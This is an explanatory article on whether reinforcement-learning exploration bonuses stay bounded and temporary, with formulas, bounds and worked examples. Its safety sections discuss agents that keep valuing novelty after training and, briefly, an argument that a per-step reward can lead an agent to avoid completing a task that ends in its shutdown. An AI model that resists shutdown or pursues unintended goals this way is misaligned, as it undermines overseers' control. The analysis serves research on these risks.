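# Whether exploration bonuses stay bounded and temporary in reinforcement learning agents

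## What exploration bonuses are and what it means to call them temporary

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. A learning algorithm then makes actions that led to high reward more likely. An exploration bonus is a small extra reward that designers add for reaching states that are new to the agent or hard for it to predict. They add it because some tasks give reward so rarely that an agent acting at random almost never finds the behavior it should learn.

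The standard example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To get the first reward, a key, the player has to go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. A random agent can manage any one of these, but the probabilities multiply, and *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) estimates about one reward in every half a million random steps. If a task needs N exact actions before the first reward, the expected wait grows exponentially with N. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, an algorithm that had learned many other Atari games, still scored 0 after 200 million frames when its only exploration was an occasional random move. Researchers call rewards this rare "sparse".

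A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. This makes games with sparse rewards even harder. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*).

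The bonus enters by simple addition. In the form that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives, with shorter symbols, the agent's reward at each step is

r = e + βi

where e is the task reward, i is the exploration bonus and β, the bonus weight, sets how much the bonus counts. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the weight vary with time, because designers can lower it on a schedule as training goes on (annealing).

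Picking up the key earns the same task reward every time, but the bonus for entering the key's room depends on everything the agent has done before and should be much smaller by the thousandth visit. That dependence on history is why one might call the bonus temporary.

### Four ways to compute the bonus

The oldest idea is to count. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the count-based bonus is

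i = 1/√n(s), or sometimes i = 1/n(s)

and it falls because every visit raises n. The square root comes from statistics: the agent's uncertainty about a state shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the bonus tracks how much there is left to learn there. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, also cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus no larger than a multiple of 1/n cannot guarantee near-optimal learning, because the agent explores too little. So designers have a reason to keep the bonus from fading too fast.

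Counting breaks down when the state is a screen full of pixels, since almost no screen ever recurs exactly and n stays at zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible screen, and looked at how that probability moves when the screen appears once more. Call the probability ρ before and ρ′ after. If the model were really counting, ρ would equal N/T for some count N out of a total T, and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(T + 1). Solving the two equations gives

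N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability a model assigns to a screen rises from 10% to 11% after it sees the screen once more, the pseudo-count is about 9; if the probability rises only to 10.1%, the pseudo-count is about 90. The bonus in the experiments was β/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count and β = 0.05. The bonus falls because, once the model has seen many similar screens, seeing another barely changes the probability, which makes N large.

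Prediction offers a different route. In Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, a network f takes the current state s and action a and predicts a compact description φ of the next state s′. The forward-prediction bonus is the squared error:

i = ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖²

The bonus should fall because f trains on the agent's own experience, so its predictions improve wherever the agent has spent time. But f cannot learn to predict randomness, such as static on a television screen, so the bonus stays high there and keeps attracting the agent. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

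Random network distillation, or RND, is an attempt to keep the prediction error and lose the television. Its designers take a neural network g with random weights and freeze it. A second network h trains on the states the agent visits and learns to copy g's output:

i = ‖h(s) − g(s)‖²

The error on familiar states should fall with experience because h has been trained on them. Since g always gives the same output for the same input, there is no randomness in its output to keep the error high. How far the error falls in a real training run has to be measured.

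All four formulas measure novelty against the agent's whole past, which makes them lifelong bonuses. Episodic bonuses measure it only against the current episode, which is one playthrough from start to finish. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) covers one of these, E3B, which compares each observation with earlier ones from the same episode and erases that record when the episode ends. A room the agent has entered ten thousand times therefore counts as new again when the next episode starts, and nothing in the formula makes the bonus shrink over training.

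### Five claims that share one phrase

"Bounded and temporary" can mean at least five things, and people who use the phrase may not all mean the same one.

- A ceiling: no single step's bonus exceeds some fixed number.
- A fading average: the bonus per step, averaged over a longer and longer run, tends to zero.
- A finite total: all the bonuses the agent will ever receive add up to a finite sum.
- No final effect: by the end of training, the bonus no longer changes which actions the learning algorithm favours.
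- No lasting taste: the agent never comes to value novelty for its own sake.

A ceiling on the bonus is the easiest property to guarantee. With the pseudo-count formula above, the bonus cannot exceed 0.05/√0.01 = 0.5. *CDE* (2025), a method for language models, sets a stricter ceiling. It rewards the model for answers to which the model itself assigns low probability, and caps that bonus at a fraction of the task reward.

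If a bonus has a finite lifetime total, its long-run average is zero, but a bonus with a long-run average of zero can still have an infinite total. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent chooses permanently between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and leaves the display off, and playing with the display, which keeps producing digits and colours by a random rule the agent already knows. Whichever it chooses, a count-based bonus on what the agent observes has a long-run average of zero and an infinite lifetime total. A bonus for information gain, the change in the agent's beliefs about the alarm, has an expected lifetime total of exactly two bits.

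The count-based bonus is still harmful in this machine, even though its average fades. Over any scoring period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection, which would answer the question about the alarm, in favour of a display from which the agent can learn nothing.

A bonus that never fades can also leave the best policy unchanged. If an agent receives a bonus of 1 at every step, in every state, in a task that never ends, every policy's return rises by 1/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. But Caron and colleagues warn that a bonus that differs between states may, if it persists, bias the trained policy away from the best solution to the task.

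### A reward in training and a goal in the agent

The claim about a lasting taste concerns the agent that training produces, whereas the other four concern numbers in the training process and their effect on it.

A reward is a signal that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the agent. A goal is something the trained agent steers towards, whether or not anyone is still computing rewards. A goal is terminal if the agent pursues it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent pursues it as a means to something else. The well-known essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues for keeping reward and goal separate. Its central metaphor is that reward "chisels" habits of thought into an agent. For example, rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever routines it used to recognise trash and move towards it, and the robot need not care about the reward itself.

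How reward shapes an agent's goals is disputed. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three broad kinds of motivation that could all earn the highest reward in the same training run. The agent might seek reward, or something closely tied to it. It might want something else in the long term and collect reward to keep its influence. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. For example, an agent that opens every unopened door in a game would earn the same rewards whether it values new rooms, wants the bonus, has learned that treasure tends to lie behind doors, or has a door-opening reflex.

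Given that distinction, none of the four claims about the training process guarantees the claim about the agent.

A ceiling on the bonus may do little to limit its effect on the policy. Early in Montezuma's Revenge there is no task reward, so the agent learns only from the bonus, however small it is. Common practice also removes the bonus's scale. In the curiosity study, Burda and colleagues divided rewards by a running estimate of the spread of returns, then rescaled the training signal in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. With this scaling, when the bonus is the only reward, caps of 0.5 and 50 would affect the policy about equally.

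A human example illustrates the fading average most clearly. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes a reader who buys a novel, cannot put it down, finishes it and loses all curiosity about how it ends. The reader then goes straight back to the bookshop. Each curiosity ends once satisfied, while the reader's fondness for the bookshop grows. Ady and colleagues deliberately built a simple agent with the same pattern. It pursues each target briefly but keeps updating its long-term preference for places that induce curiosity.

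A finite total is no better protection, because a preference can persist after the reward that produced it stops. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze for 3 million steps, then trained 96 of them on a second goal for another 3 million. After the second stage, they still preferred features of the first goal, even ones the second goal lacked. These were toy agents rewarded for reaching objects, not for novelty, so the result does not show that exploration bonuses leave a preference for novelty.

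Suppose designers anneal the exploration bonus to zero, and the agent spends the rest of training in mazes it already knows. If the agent still had a tendency to seek novelty, the learning algorithm would have little opportunity to correct it, because the mazes would contain nothing new. The tendency might fade anyway. But if it persisted, it would show only when the agent encountered something new, probably after deployment. Researchers call this sort of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent outside its training conditions but pursues a goal nobody intended.

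Conversely, an agent could collect a large bonus at every step forever and still treat novelty purely as a way of getting reward.

This matters for safety because, as *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues, near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. An agent running a company's servers should usually repeat what has worked before. If it still valued novelty after training, it would have a reason to try commands it had never run. Tests that resembled training might miss this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) raises a similar worry about models that seek a grader's approval, which is that nothing ties their behaviour to what the developers intended once no grader is present.

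The risks are greater with much more capable systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, a reply to Elon Musk's proposal to build AI around curiosity, argues that a maximally curious AI would not be safe for humanity. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that an AI that valued fascination would probably have better options than keeping people around.

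### Three positions

Many researchers expect exploration bonuses to shrink as states become familiar, which *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a form of implicit scheduling. They also hold that annealing or a larger task reward can deal with any bonus that remains.

Others hold that a bonus lasts as long as the agent keeps encountering things it has not seen or cannot predict. On this view, bonuses fade only in small environments with little noise, and would last indefinitely in a large or noisy enough one.

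On another view, the size of the bonus matters less than how capable the agent becomes, because finding things out is useful for almost any goal. A capable agent would investigate when it had something to gain and stop when it did not. *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that such an agent's need for curious behaviour would not imply that it valued curiosity for its own sake.

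## The argument that bonuses fade as the agent learns

People who expect exploration bonuses to fade think of a bonus as a measure of ignorance. The agent earns extra reward for going somewhere because it does not yet know what happens there. Each visit brings data that reduce the agent's uncertainty, so the bonus shrinks without anyone having to switch it off.

Designers have long intended exploration bonuses to fade as the agent learns. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that "we would like the intrinsic rewards to vanish in the limit" where the agent's model of the world becomes correct. By then the agent should have explored enough and be learning mainly from the task reward. In 2025, Caron and colleagues called for bonuses that "naturally fade to zero once the local environment dynamics is well understood". Ady and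 colleagues describe decaying bonuses as a way to encourage visits to a state only until the agent has a large enough sample.

Whether designers get what they want depends on the bonus. The case is easiest to check for bonuses that count visits.

### How fast a count-based bonus fades

Suppose an agent lives in a world with finitely many states and actions. Call each combination of a state and an action a pair, and let K be the number of pairs. The bonus for the nth visit to a pair is 1/√n, so the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. (A bonus weight would multiply every figure below by the same number.)

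Each of these payments obeys

1/√n ≤ 2(√n − √(n−1))

because the right-hand side equals 2/(√n + √(n−1)), and that denominator is never more than 2√n. Adding up the right-hand side from the first visit to the nth, everything cancels except 2√n. So n visits to one pair earn at most 2√n.

Now let the agent take T steps in all. Since later visits to a pair earn less than earlier ones, the agent collects most by spreading its visits evenly, T/K to each pair. That gives

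total ≤ K × 2√(T/K) = 2√(KT)

average per step ≤ 2√(K/T)

For a bonus of 1/n, the payments from one pair add up to at most 1 + ln n, and the same even spread gives a total of at most K(1 + ln(T/K)). With 100 pairs, the ceilings are:

| Bonus | Steps | Total at most | Average per step at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| 1/√n | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.02 |
| 1/n | 10,000 | 561 | 0.056 |
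| 1/n | 1,000,000 | 1,021 | 0.001 |

These ceilings hold whatever the agent does. Even an agent that ignored its task and pursued only the bonus could not average more than 0.02 per step over a million steps, because collecting the bonus reduces it.

Both totals still grow without limit, because an agent that runs forever must visit at least one pair infinitely often, and neither 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … nor 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has a finite sum. This hardly matters in practice for the 1/n bonus, because the ceiling of 1,021 would take about 27 billion steps to double. The 1/√n total grows much faster, increasing tenfold for every hundredfold increase in steps.

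Whether an average bonus of 0.02 is small depends on the task. In a game that yields one point every 1,000 steps, the average task reward is 0.001 per step, so the bonus is 20 times larger. The average also covers only the pairs the agent visits, and a pair it has never tried still offers the full bonus of 1, even after a million steps elsewhere.

### A guarantee of near-optimal behaviour

A small bonus would not be reassuring if the agent had settled on a bad policy by the time the bonus faded. The classical theory of exploration addresses this concern, as the example of a row of slot machines illustrates.

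Each machine pays between 0 and 1 per pull, and the agent does not know the average payouts. After n pulls of one machine, it can put a margin of error around the average so far:

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

where δ is the chance that the true average lies outside the margin. With δ = 5%, the margin is about 0.14 after 100 pulls and 0.014 after 10,000. The agent always pulls the machine with the highest average plus margin. If that machine's margin is narrow, the machine must be close to the best one. If the margin is wide, the pull gives the agent information it needs. The margin is a 1/√n bonus.

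Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended this idea to worlds where actions also change the agent's state. Their algorithm MBIE-EB records, for each pair, the average reward R and the fraction P of tries that led to each next state s′. It then computes a value for each pair:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a)

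Here the sum runs over next states and the maximum over the actions available in each. The value of an action is the reward it usually brings, plus the discounted value of the best continuation and a bonus for inexperience with that action. The agent always takes the action with the highest value.

Strehl and Littman proved that in any finite world, with high probability, this agent's policy comes within a chosen tolerance ε of the best achievable task return on all but a limited number of steps. The proof starts by making β large enough that the agent almost certainly never underestimates an action, so its plan looks at least as good as the best one possible. If the plan keeps to pairs the agent has tried many times, the agent's estimates are accurate, so the plan must be nearly as good as the best one. Otherwise, the agent has a fair chance of soon reaching a pair it has tried too rarely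 and learning from it. This can happen only a limited number of times, because there are finitely many pairs and each needs finitely many tries.

The limit can be enormous. If constants and logarithms are left out, it is

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

for S states and A actions. With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.5 (the highest possible return being 10), that comes to 20 billion steps. This was the best limit that Strehl and Littman could prove, and the truth may be far lower. The best lower bound they knew of, with the same simplifications, gives 2,000.

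The guarantee also uses a large bonus. In the same example, with a 5% chance of failure, the formula for β gives more than 20, while the largest task reward is 1. The theorem supports the claim that a bonus's effect can be temporary, but the claim that the bonus stays small from the start needs another argument.

This bonus never reaches zero either. The proof requires the algorithm to stop counting after m visits to a state-action pair, which leaves a permanent bonus of β/√m. Strehl and Littman chose m large enough that this remaining bonus can change the value of a policy by at most a quarter of ε. In their experiments, the agent did better with m very large or infinite, which lets the bonus keep falling.

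The theorem does not limit when the bad steps happen. An agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its world, and Strehl and Littman expect any learner to make mistakes once it gets there. A cleaning robot that had swept the same ground floor for a year could find the stairs and start exploring again with a full bonus, which is how the bonus is meant to work under this theory.

### Why the bonus must not fade too fast

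The 1/n bonus in the table shrinks faster than 1/√n, but Kolter and Ng proved that it cannot provide this guarantee. Their theorem covers every bonus that is at most β/nᵖ, with p above ½. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that for each such bonus, there is some finite world where an agent using it has a more than 15% chance of falling short of near-optimal behaviour for an unlimited number of steps.

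After 100 pulls of a slot machine, the agent's estimate of its average payout can easily be 0.05 too low. A bonus of 1/√100 = 0.1 covers that error, but a bonus of 1/100 = 0.01 does not. If the machine is the best by a small margin, an agent with the smaller bonus may stop playing it. The agent then collects no more data on the machine, so neither the estimate nor the bonus changes again.

A count-based bonus cannot be temporary in the sense of having a finite lifetime total and still guarantee that the agent ends up near-optimal. The total is finite only if the bonus falls faster than 1/n, where n is the number of visits, and the guarantee is lost once the bonus falls faster than 1/√n (p = ½). A bonus of 1/n², for example, adds up to at most about 1.64 per state-action pair, or about 164 over 100 pairs, however long the agent runs, but it falls too fast for the guarantee to hold.

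A faster fade can be reasonable if the designer has a different goal. In *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, Kolter and Ng prove that an agent with a 1/n bonus soon behaves almost like an ideal Bayesian agent, which starts with probabilities for every possible world and maximises the reward it expects given those beliefs. The ideal agent also stops trying an action once it expects more reward from doing other things, so it can stay wrong about that action forever.

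### Information gain and its limit

Visit counts are only a stand-in for uncertainty. A bonus for information gain measures uncertainty directly, and here the case for fading is stronger.

The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability p to each way the world might be. The entropy of the prior measures how uncertain it is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely possibilities have 2 bits. The expected bonus for an observation is the amount by which the agent expects its entropy to fall. Over a lifetime, the entropy after one observation is the entropy before the next, so the intermediate terms cancel:

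expected total = starting entropy − expected entropy at the end

Entropy cannot go below zero, so the agent's expected total bonus cannot exceed the entropy of its prior, which is the number of bits of information it lacked at the start.

Viteri and colleagues supply a prior for their alarm machine that makes this easy to work through. The alarm never rings with probability ½. It rings at its first opportunity with probability ¼, at its second with probability ⅛, and so on. The entropy is

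½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2 bits

Whether the agent inspects the machine at startup or plays with the display, it hears the alarm if it rings. From the prior, one can work out how many bits the agent expects to have earned at each point:

| Moment | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| After startup | 1 | 0 |
| After the alarm's first chance to ring | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| After its third chance | 1.88 | 1.59 |
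| After its fifth chance | 1.97 | 1.87 |
| In the limit | 2 | 2 |

The inspecting agent is ahead at every finite time, and the bonus favours inspection under any discount factor below 1. The display's known randomness earns no bonus. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, likewise showed that an agent built to maximise information gain does not treat noise as information.

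In the last row, where the designer scores the agent on its undiscounted lifetime total, inspecting and playing tie at 2 bits, so the bonus no longer gives a reason to inspect. The player can never rule out a very late alarm, but after a long silence it is almost sure that the alarm will never ring, so on average its uncertainty vanishes. Viteri and colleagues prove that such a tie cannot happen when the number of possible worlds is finite and the prior gives each one nonzero probability. In that case, if any policy gathers all the available evidence, the policies with the highest lifetime information gain are exactly the ones that do so.

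The sum cancels for only a few ways of scoring a change of belief. Viteri and colleagues compare two sources of information about four fair coins. One reveals all four results at once, and the other reveals only three, one at a time. Information gain gives 4 bits for the full source and 3 for the partial one. An alternative bonus, which adds up how far each probability moves at each step, gives 1.875 for the full source and 3 for the partial one. Three small revisions involve more total movement than one large one, so an agent with this bonus prefers the source that reveals less.

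A finite limit also requires a prior with finite entropy. Suppose the agent is learning the bias of a coin, which could be any number between 0 and 1. The agent learns less from each flip than from the one before, but every fourfold increase in the number of flips adds roughly one more bit, without end. As with the count-based bonuses, the bonus per step fades but the lifetime total is infinite.

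Even then the fading matters, because an agent with a discount factor gives most weight to near-term rewards. Caron and colleagues prove that, under conditions that let the agent's beliefs converge to the truth, the information gain from each further observation tends to zero. The value of every policy then converges to its value for the task alone. This is close to what the optimists want to show, which is that the bonus no longer affects which policy is best by the end of training.

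### A fading bonus can still steer badly

The count-based bonus that Viteri and colleagues tried on the alarm machine shows why fading is not enough. Every observation carries one of four labels, 0 to 3, and the agent receives a bonus of 1/√(N + 1) for an observation whose label it has seen N times before. Over H steps, every policy earns between √H and 4√H, so the lifetime total is infinite and the long-run average is zero.

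But the policies earn different amounts along the way. If the agent inspects, the display goes dark, almost every later observation has the label 0, and the agent earns at most 2√H + 2 in total. If it keeps the display running, it sees a wider spread of labels and can earn at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4.

| Steps | Inspecting earns at most | Playing can earn at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 202 | 278 |
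| 1,000,000 | 2,002 | 2,824 |

Between 10,000 and a million steps, the average bonus falls about tenfold for both, while the player's lead grows from at least 76 to at least 822. Because of this lead, the policies that maximise the bonus skip the inspection once the scoring period reaches 64 steps. All policies tie on lifetime total and on long-run average, so scoring by either does not help.

This is consistent with the guarantee for MBIE-EB, which measures the agent at each step against the best it could still do from its current state. Strehl and Littman chose this standard because an agent in an unknown world is bound to make early mistakes, some of them permanent. In the alarm machine, the choice at startup is permanent, so an agent that skips the inspection can act perfectly from then on and still never recover what it lost.

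The example contains no task reward, and in a real system a task reward that depended on the alarm could outweigh the display. Viteri and colleagues also study policies that maximise the bonus exactly, rather than the policies that training would find. But the example still shows that a bonus with a vanishing average can do more than limited harm, because the bonus needs to last only until the agent makes an irreversible choice.

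### What the argument needs

The sums for count-based bonuses require a finite number of states that the agent can tell apart, because K must stay fixed while T grows. If every step brings a new pair, then K = T and the bonus never falls. The agent must also return to the same states, or to states it can recognise as similar. Ady and colleagues point out that the same situation is unlikely to recur in a large, complex world, so the argument depends on the agent's ability to generalise. But if the agent treats two different rooms as one, the bonus for the second room may be gone before the agent has seen it.

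The agent also needs dynamics it can learn, which means a world that does not change. Ady and colleagues note that a decaying bonus gives the agent no reason to return to a place it has already sampled, even if the place has changed since. Dyna-Q+, a system from 1990, instead gave a bonus that grew with the time since the last visit. Such a bonus is sensible in a changing world, and it is permanent by design.

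Randomness in the environment can keep some bonuses from fading. Achiam and Sastry tested a bonus for surprisal, −log P(s′ | s, a), which is high when the agent's model gave the observed next state a low probability. They acknowledged that this bonus is open to the noisy-TV problem and does not vanish even when the model becomes perfect, but argued that this might not matter if the agent finds the task reward before the bonus is reduced to noise. Their other bonus rewarded learning progress, the improvement in the model's prediction after an update, and it vanishes once the model stops changing.

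Finally, the agent needs a model that is able to learn the dynamics. Caron and colleagues assume that the prior does not rule out the true dynamics and that random noise has a simple known form. Under further assumptions about smoothness, they show that the bonus shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d the number of dimensions of the state and action together, and α the smoothness of the dynamics. With α = 1 and two dimensions, a tenfold drop in the bonus takes 10,000 times as much data. With ten dimensions it takes a trillion times as much. The rate assumes that the agent collects its data passively, so an agent that chooses what to observe may do better.

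A model can also stop learning before the agent has solved its task. In MountainCar, one of Achiam and Sastry's tests, a car has to get up a hill that is too steep to climb directly. The agent's model converged so quickly that the learning-progress bonus became exactly zero, and the agent did poorly.

This argument applies to the raw bonus, as the formula produces it, but designers often rescale the bonus before the agent receives it. Achiam and Sastry divided the bonus weight by the average raw bonus in each batch whenever that average exceeded 1, which made training more stable. If the raw average fell from 50 to 5, the average bonus the agent received would stay the same. It would start to shrink only once the raw average dropped below 1.

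## The argument that bonuses last when novelty does not run out

The calculation showing that a count-based bonus fades assumes that K, the number of state-action pairs, stays fixed as the number of steps T grows. That assumption suits a game with 100 rooms, but some games generate new terrain for as long as the player keeps walking, and the web grows faster than anyone can read it. The argument for lasting bonuses starts from environments like these, where K grows with T.

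### A world that grows as the agent explores

Suppose that after T steps an agent has met K = Tᵃ different pairs, with a somewhere between 0 and 1, and has spread its visits evenly over them. Each pair has then had n = T/K visits. If the nth visit earns 1/√n, the average bonus per step is

(1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n)/n

After a million steps with a = 0.5, the agent has visited 1,000 pairs 1,000 times each, and its average bonus is about 0.06. With a = 0.9, it has visited about 250,000 pairs four times each, and the average bonus is about 0.7. With a = 1, every step is new and the agent always earns the full bonus of 1.

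| Steps | K = 100 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1 |

For any a below 1, the average bonus still tends to zero, as the optimists claim. But with a = 0.9, it would take more than 10²⁵ steps to fall to 0.1, which is longer than any agent will run. If K grows in proportion to T, the average does not tend to zero at all. For example, an agent that has to cross nine familiar pairs to reach each new one will average at least 0.1 per step indefinitely.

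The calculation assumes an even spread for convenience. A real agent chooses where to go, so whether something new is within reach matters much more than how much of the world the agent already knows. Suppose an agent has visited every pair it knows 10,000 times. Another visit to any of them earns about 0.01, while opening a door for the first time earns 1, a hundred times as much. When the familiar pairs had four visits each, the door would have earned only twice as much as they did. New places therefore become relatively more attractive as the bonuses for old ones shrink, and if there is always another door behind the first, the agent can keep collecting the full bonus.

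Some bonuses last even when the agent finds nothing new. Viteri and colleagues tested a bonus for empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence a later observation. In their small alarm machine, an agent that keeps the display running earns an average of half a bit per step indefinitely, because it can always change the digit on the screen.

### How a tiny bonus can postpone a task for ever

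A lasting bonus might still be harmless if it were small enough. How small it has to be depends on how far away the task reward is.

Suppose a one-off task reward of 1 lies D = 100 steps away, with nothing new on the route, while fresh novelty worth β per step is always at hand. The discount factor γ is 0.99. If the agent sets off now, the task reward is worth

γᴰ = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

and the agent gives up 100 steps of novelty, worth

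β(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴰ⁻¹) = β(1 − γᴰ)/(1 − γ) ≈ 63.4β

Once it has the reward, it can go back to collecting novelty, exactly as it would have done if it had never left. So the agent prefers to stay whenever 63.4β is more than 0.366, which means

β > (1 − γ)γᴰ/(1 − γᴰ) ≈ 0.0058

One step later, the task is still 100 steps away and novelty is still available nearby. The agent makes the same comparison and stays again, so it never collects the task reward, even though it values that reward throughout.

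With β = 0.006, setting off is worth about 0.586 and staying is worth 0.6. The bonus never exceeds its ceiling, each bonus is less than a hundredth of the task reward, and the whole discounted stream of bonuses adds up to less than the reward of 1 that the agent would receive on arrival. Staying is still worth more because the agent discounts the distant reward and can have the bonus at once.

Distance lowers the threshold quickly:

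| Steps to the task reward | Agent stays for ever if β exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.0058 |
| 500 | 0.00007 |

Making the agent more patient helps only a little. With γ = 0.999, the threshold at 100 steps rises to 0.0095, and no discount factor below 1 can raise it above 1/D, which is 0.01 for D = 100.

For comparison, Burda and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 on curiosity and 1 on the game score in five Atari games with sparse rewards, without tuning either. That weighting would be above the threshold if the raw bonus stayed near 1. The comparison is loose because the raw bonus in those games had its own scale.

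*Goal Hijacking* considers a harsher case, in which reaching the goal ends the episode. The agent then also gives up all later novelty, and with the numbers above, the threshold drops to (1 − γ)γᴰ, or about 0.0037. The essay notes that a designer could in principle always make the task reward large enough, because the discounted bonuses can never total more than β/(1 − γ) times the largest bonus. With β = 0.01 and a largest bonus of 1, that cap is 1. But the task reward needed to exceed it is 1/γᴰ, which is 2.7 at 100 steps, about 150 at 500 and about 23,000 at 1,000. *Goal Hijacking* applies the same reasoning to shutdown. If an agent receives some reward at every step while it stays active, it may lose more reward by completing a task that ends with it switching off than it gains from the task.

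All of this assumes an agent that finds the best policy for its combined reward. Training is less exact, but it can lead to a similar failure. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) uses the term "couch-potato" behaviour for the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent in a maze watches a television instead of looking for a valuable goal. The paper's remedy is an episodic bonus that counts an observation as novel only if the agent could not easily have reached it from something it has already seen in the episode. This removes the reward for sitting still, but an agent that kept travelling through an endless world would keep earning the bonus.

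### Curiosity with no particular object

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, worries that a curiosity drive on its own is undirected. It might lead an AI to simulate Rule 110 forever, finding deeper and deeper patterns and ignoring the physical universe. Rule 110 is a simple computation that repeatedly recolours a row of black and white cells, based on each cell's colour and those of its two neighbours. With the right starting row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can, so the patterns never run out. Byrnes says the AI might also study the shapes of clouds forever, ignoring people and technology. He therefore expects designers to need another drive that directs attention to things like human language, at least early in training.

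The usual answers to the noisy-TV problem do not help here, because Rule 110 contains no randomness. Every pattern in it is real and learnable, so a bonus for learning progress, which ignores static on a screen, would keep rewarding the agent for studying it. The agent never runs out of things to learn because its computing power is limited. An ideal reasoner that knew the rule and the starting row would already know everything that follows from them, so its bonus for information gain would be zero.

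In Byrnes's other example, he is trapped in a burning house, and an AI that cares about his welfare is also very curious about how people behave when they are on fire. He does not want that curiosity to compete with its concern for him. A novelty bonus would be close to its maximum here, because people work hard to keep such events rare. An AI that gave enough weight to his life would still go in and save him. But the bonus would count against saving him for no useful purpose, and nobody can check in advance every situation in which it might change the AI's decision.

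Both examples are thought experiments about a trained AI's goals. They assume that a bonus in training, or some other cause, has led the AI to value novelty for its own sake. The postponement example doesn't need this assumption as long as the bonus is still part of the reward that the agent maximises.

### An agent smaller than its world

The arguments so far rely on new things continuing to arrive. The big world hypothesis, proposed by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed, implies that old things can become new to the agent again. As quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. According to the Canadian AI institute Amii's summary of one of Javed's talks (2023), such an agent therefore could not represent the best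 policy even with infinite data.

In a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls the hypothesis obvious because the world contains many other agents, each as complex as the learner. An agent must therefore rely on severe approximations. It tunes them to the part of the world it is currently in and has to learn again when it moves on. Javed and Sutton expect this to stay true no matter how fast computing power grows.

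Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that a small agent cannot store everything in the world, so it has to choose what to keep. If an exploration bonus depends on what the agent remembers, the bonus returns for whatever the agent has dropped.

A small calculation shows how much this changes. Suppose the agent multiplies all its visit counts by 0.999 at every step and then adds 1 for the pair it is visiting. However long it runs, its counts never add up to more than

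M = 1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = 1,000

If it spreads its visits evenly over K pairs, and K is well below M, each count settles near M/K and the bonus settles near

√(K/M)

The formula now depends on the size of the memory instead of the number of steps, so a forgetful agent keeps receiving a novelty bonus even in a small closed world. With 100 pairs, the bonus stays at about 0.3 forever. An agent with a perfect memory would average 0.02 over a million steps in the same world.

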